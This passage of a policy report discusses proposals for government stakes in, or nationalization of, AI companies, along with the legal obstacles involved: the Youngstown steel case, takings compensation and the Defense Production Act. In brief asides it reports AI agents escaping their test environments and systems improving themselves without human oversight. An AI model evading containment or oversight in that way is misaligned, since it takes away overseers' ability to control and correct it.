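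Kalash suggests that a small public stake could work as political insurance for a company, because giving up some equity may cost less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced breakup. A government that owns part of a company may also investigate it less aggressively. He therefore wants rules that deny the company any exemption from antitrust or liability law, preference in government purchasing or automatic rescue if it fails.

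Axios noticed that the same problem applies to releases, because a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to hold back a model. Suppose officials learn that a model is dangerous, but delaying it would cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, or $17 billion. A government with no shares would lose nothing directly, while one with 5 percent would lose about $850 million and one with half the company would lose $8.5 billion. A far-sighted government might still delay the model because its misuse would harm the public, but the shares would lose value immediately, and nobody might ever see the harm that the delay prevented.

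The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make this their main objection to the senator's bill in their essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They cite Norway as a warning, because its wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this hasn't made the companies greener, and dependence on oil has held the government back from acting on climate change. They would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build competing models. Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, though they admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

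This is a good objection to relying on ownership for restraint. It is weaker against a fund that only shares money, especially if the fund can't vote and a separate regulator controls releases.

### The Trump administration's shareholdings

Trump liked the idea of shares. On 5 June he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies", and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it (quoted by Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A few days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes this as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI, which had raised the idea first, though its offer wasn't completely voluntary either, because it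 needs officials' goodwill to launch its products.

His administration had already taken a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely by turning grants that Congress had approved for chip factories into a purchase of shares. It cited domestic manufacturing, national security and a return for taxpayers as its reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in about 20 private companies by June 2026 (cited in Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Some of these are "golden shares", which let the holder veto particular decisions however little of the company it owns.

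Lichtenberg also doubts that the public would get a bargain. OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, so a public stake might turn into a bailout. The risk is lower if the government gets the shares for free, but officials could still spend public money later to protect their value.

In late November, Trump said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and that it was "probably not too late". According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), no talks had taken place. The day before Trump's remark, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him. It allegedly did so because the White House had lobbied hard for his return. If that is true, the administration influenced the choice of Nvidia's chief executive without owning a share, which is more control than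 a non-voting 5 percent stake would have given it.

Kalash describes reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for the public computing power the company has used. The stake would give the government a return on public money, and that reason would apply even if Sarvam's models had no dangerous capabilities.

### Failed companies and outright nationalization

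In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed full public ownership for a different reason in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They think the companies may never make a lasting profit because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, rival products perform much alike, and competitors only a few months behind give similar models away. If OpenAI and Anthropic collapse, they say, the government should take them over because many people would still find their products useful.

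They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, with oversight from Congress and civil service pay. The computing side would become a public utility, like a local water or electricity supplier. Their objection to the senator's fund doesn't apply to this plan, because a public laboratory has no share price for officials to protect.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued on 30 October for nationalization without waiting for a collapse. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" shouldn't control. His evidence included a September post by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

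Ackerman also uses Anthropic's own draft safety bill against the company. The draft would let regulators seek to block a model that risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and he reads this as permission for models to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, because California and New York use almost the same number to decide when special duties begin, and a company that causes smaller harms can still face lawsuits and prosecution. But his argument shows that when a company proposes mandatory reporting as an alternative to heavier control, someone can cite the proposal as a reason for nationalization.

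Gizmodo, commenting on the senator's plan, also preferred full nationalization because of the danger, and thought the Intel stake made it harder for Trump's side to object. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right that AI will destroy people's livelihoods, they can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes a milder proposal. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that has produced electricity since the 1930s. Congress created it after turning down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and its factories. Kim reports that advocates want similar public management of computing, electricity and data. Some also want golden shares that would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

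### Whether anyone cited a capability report

| Proposal | What the public would get | Main stated ground | Evidence of capability cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, June | 50% of the stock, with votes | Shared wealth; also jobs and danger | None specific |
| OpenAI, reported in July | 5% of the stock | Shared wealth | None |
| Trump, June to November | Shares, on unstated terms | Shared wealth | None |
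| Jacobin, July | More than the senator's 50% | Jobs | Executives' public predictions |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders, August | Whole companies, after a collapse | Financial failure | None; they doubt the forecasts of AGI |
| Ackerman, October | Whole companies | Danger | Researchers' public estimates; Anthropic's draft bill |
| Advocates described by Kim, November | Golden shares with a safety veto | Danger and concentrated power | None specific |

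None of these proposals relies on a report that a developer made to a government. Most concern who deserves AI profits or whether OpenAI can pay its bills, and red-team results can't answer either question. Only people arguing that AI is dangerous could have used such a report, and they used public statements instead.

The closest link between disclosure and calls for nationalization is Anthropic's warning about Mythos. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that these calls first appeared after the launch of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic warned that Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. The warning may well have strengthened the case for public ownership, but Anthropic made it publicly, and could have briefed the same officials privately. The calls also returned soon after the Pentagon dispute,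 which had already prompted talk of nationalization, so it's hard to know how much the warning added.

In his article, however, Ackerman complains that most people can't see inside the companies and have to guess whether they are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Someone with that complaint might be less drawn to nationalization if a regulator he trusted could check the companies' claims. But a confidential report to the White House would leave him knowing no more than before.

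Of these proposals, the golden share would make capability reports most useful to the state. An official with a safety veto needs to know what a model can do before its release, and could act on that information without owning the company, seizing anything or going to court. This appeals to people who want restraint, but a veto can also give officials the kind of leverage that the controls on Fable 5 probably gave them.

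### Whether companies' own warnings invite nationalization

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed the companies for the senator's popularity. In a post of 5 June that Ma quotes, he said Altman and Amodei had begun to take back their predictions of mass job losses, but "the damage to public trust is done". He opposed the bill, though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax". He feared that a government-owned AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and make people's access to services depend on approved behaviour.

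Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had made a similar prediction in March. He said the industry would bring nationalization on itself if it claimed to be taking everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. In June he said he had spent six months warning other executives. Palantir sells to the military, so Karp has his own reasons for wanting other companies to cooperate with it.

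This is partly true, since Jacobin's argument depends on executives' warnings about jobs and Ackerman's draws on researchers' warnings about extinction. Without those warnings, both arguments would have needed other evidence.

But the administration's own shareholdings are evidence against Sacks's explanation. Cato lists about 20 companies in which the government has taken shares. They include Intel and several mineral firms, which aren't known for predicting that their products would end most office work or cause human extinction. Anthropic has issued some of the most alarming warnings in the industry, and in February the administration tried to stop buying its products. OpenAI came closest to giving up shares, and it had offered them.

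Layoffs also make people worry about their jobs, as executives' warnings do. According to Lichtenberg, technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people in 2026 by early June, and several gave AI investment as the reason. Karp thinks some of them used AI as an excuse. If executives had said nothing about unemployment, critics would have had fewer statements to quote, but laid-off workers would still have been angry.

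Sacks is probably right that public warnings help people who already want nationalization, but the evidence that warnings created the demand is weak. Even if he were entirely right, that would be a reason for executives to be careful about what they say on television. A columnist couldn't use a confidential report on a hacking model unless someone leaked it. Officials would read the report, but they have other ways to get control.

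### The steel seizure and the need for Congress

A president can't simply order officials to take over an AI company, whatever he concludes from a report. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government.

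The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the seizure needed authority from the Constitution or from a statute, and Truman had neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the majority opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Officials who wanted to seize Anthropic would therefore look first for a statute that allowed it.

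The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property for defence, which would have been the most obvious legal basis for a takeover, but Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953. Truman could have tried to use it on the steel mills in 1952, but the government told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too slow for the emergency. The powers that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic come from a different part of the Act, which covers orders and allocations. A court might well take the lapse of the requisition power as a sign that Congress didn't want the allocation power used to seize property.

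The Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower power. If Congress has authorised the purchase of goods exclusively for the armed forces, the president can order them from a manufacturer, and can take over the plant if its owner refuses. Congress wrote the law for factories, and a company could argue that a model on a server is neither a plant nor an article the plant makes. Nobody knows how a court would rule, but a president who wanted Anthropic's next model for the military would have at least an arguable case.

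Congress could also pass a new law. jhallard leaves the legal questions aside, assuming that a determined government can change the rules when the stakes are high enough. There is some precedent for this, since Congress removed the protection of census records within months of the US entering the Second World War. The assumption is less safe in peacetime, because a nationalization bill would need votes from members who have AI companies and data centres in their states, and several of those companies can afford a great deal of lobbying.

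The steel case also shows how quickly courts can act. Truman had to return the mills, unchanged, in less than eight weeks. In that time, a government in control of an AI company could copy its weights. A judge could order the government to delete the copies, but the company would find it very hard to check that every agency had done so.

### What the government would have to pay

Even with a valid statute, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value, for private property it took for public use. Taking all of OpenAI would have cost $852 billion at the March valuation. Paying for the half of the industry the senator proposed taking would cost the full $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

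Taking over a company temporarily costs money too. During the Second World War the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha, which lost its customers because it could no longer serve them. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for that loss as well as for the use of the building. An AI company whose customers moved to a competitor during a government takeover could make a similar claim, probably for a very large sum.

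The Sanders bill avoids the need for compensation by calling the transfer a tax, since courts don't usually treat taxes as takings. The summary uses the term "excise tax," probably because the Constitution requires a tax on property itself to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here.

A court might not accept that the bill is a tax. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, almost half of it in one season, to keep prices up. It held that this was a taking and that the growers were owed compensation, although the government could have limited their sales without paying. A law that makes companies hand over half their stock looks rather similar. The bill's defenders would answer that the raisin programme wasn't a tax and that Congress has very broad power to tax. With trillions of dollars at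 stake, the companies would sue.

The other proposals raise fewer difficulties. A company that volunteers 5 percent of its shares would have no grounds to sue, though Congress would still have to appropriate the dividends before the executive could spend them. The government could also acquire a failed company cheaply. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury acquired about 61 percent of the new company, using rescue money that Congress had already provided, and later sold its shares.

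So the law makes it hardest for a government to take over a successful company against its will, which is what critics of early notice fear most.

### What a takeover would capture

Suppose Congress passes the law and finds the money. The government might still end up with much less than it paid for.

According to jhallard, a nationalized AI company could lose its value if its researchers left. A steel mill keeps its value when its managers leave because other people know how to make steel. But AI training runs succeed or fail for reasons that nobody fully understands, and much of the knowledge of what works is in a few researchers' heads. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so these researchers can leave at will, and many of the most important ones are already rich enough not to need the job. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions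 of dollars each, and by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up with the top American laboratories.

A leading company also depends on processes that reinforce one another. Customers produce data that improve the next model, their payments help the company raise money for more computing power, and each model helps engineers write the code for its successor. All of this slows down if the government seizes the company and customers lose confidence in it. The government would also inherit contracts to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which the company signed when it expected to keep growing. In jhallard's scenario, officials gain control of the company, but its competitors take the lead.

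This thought experiment comes from someone who has worked at an AI company and may overestimate how hard the staff are to replace. It also describes the seizure of only one company. If the government took all the leading companies at once, the researchers would have fewer places to go, at least within the United States. Some might be glad to work for the public. OpenAI attracted excellent researchers as a non-profit, before it could offer them great wealth, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect researchers to be similarly motivated on civil service pay. A researcher who already has $50 million has enough money either to quit or to stay on a lower salary.

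A government that took over an AI company would need people willing to work for it, but this obstacle may shrink as AI does more of the research. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in June that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. If that happens, a government with the weights and the chips would need fewer willing people because AI could do their work, as it could in a coup.

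The practical obstacles are good reasons for a government not to want to own an AI company, but they give it much less reason not to use a model the company has already built. The hacking model might be out of date in six months, but an intelligence agency could use it to break into many foreign networks in that time. The agency would need the weights, some chips and a few engineers, and it wouldn't need the company to be able to build another model. Officials would learn about such a model from a capability report.

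### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next steps the administration announced in the autumn did not include public ownership. On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the one-page document has no penalties or timetable. It gives the government no shares, no veto over releases and no right to a company's technology. A company that breaks its promises would face only embarrassment or Trump's displeasure, though his displeasure had already proved expensive for Anthropic.

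On 4 October, Trump named four people to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that has since demanded immediate incident reports. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.) The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists them as Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate the government's work on AI and its contacts with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

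Stan points out that the force has no budget and no statutory authority. It can't fine a company, subpoena its records, stop a release or buy shares.

However, its members also have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and it can compel companies to produce documents. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael's department buys AI for the military. A company that sends the force a candid incident report also informs a regulator that may sue it and a customer that may want the model. Nothing made public requires the members to keep those roles separate.

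The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to work with Clayton's group. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies committing fraud. Unlike Clayton's group, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but their announced targets are mostly people who might steal or misuse the technology. At the start of December there was no public sign that the government had acquired shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, or that Congress had voted on the Sanders bill. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate what AI companies have done over the past two years, which could make executives more careful about the deals they offer the president.
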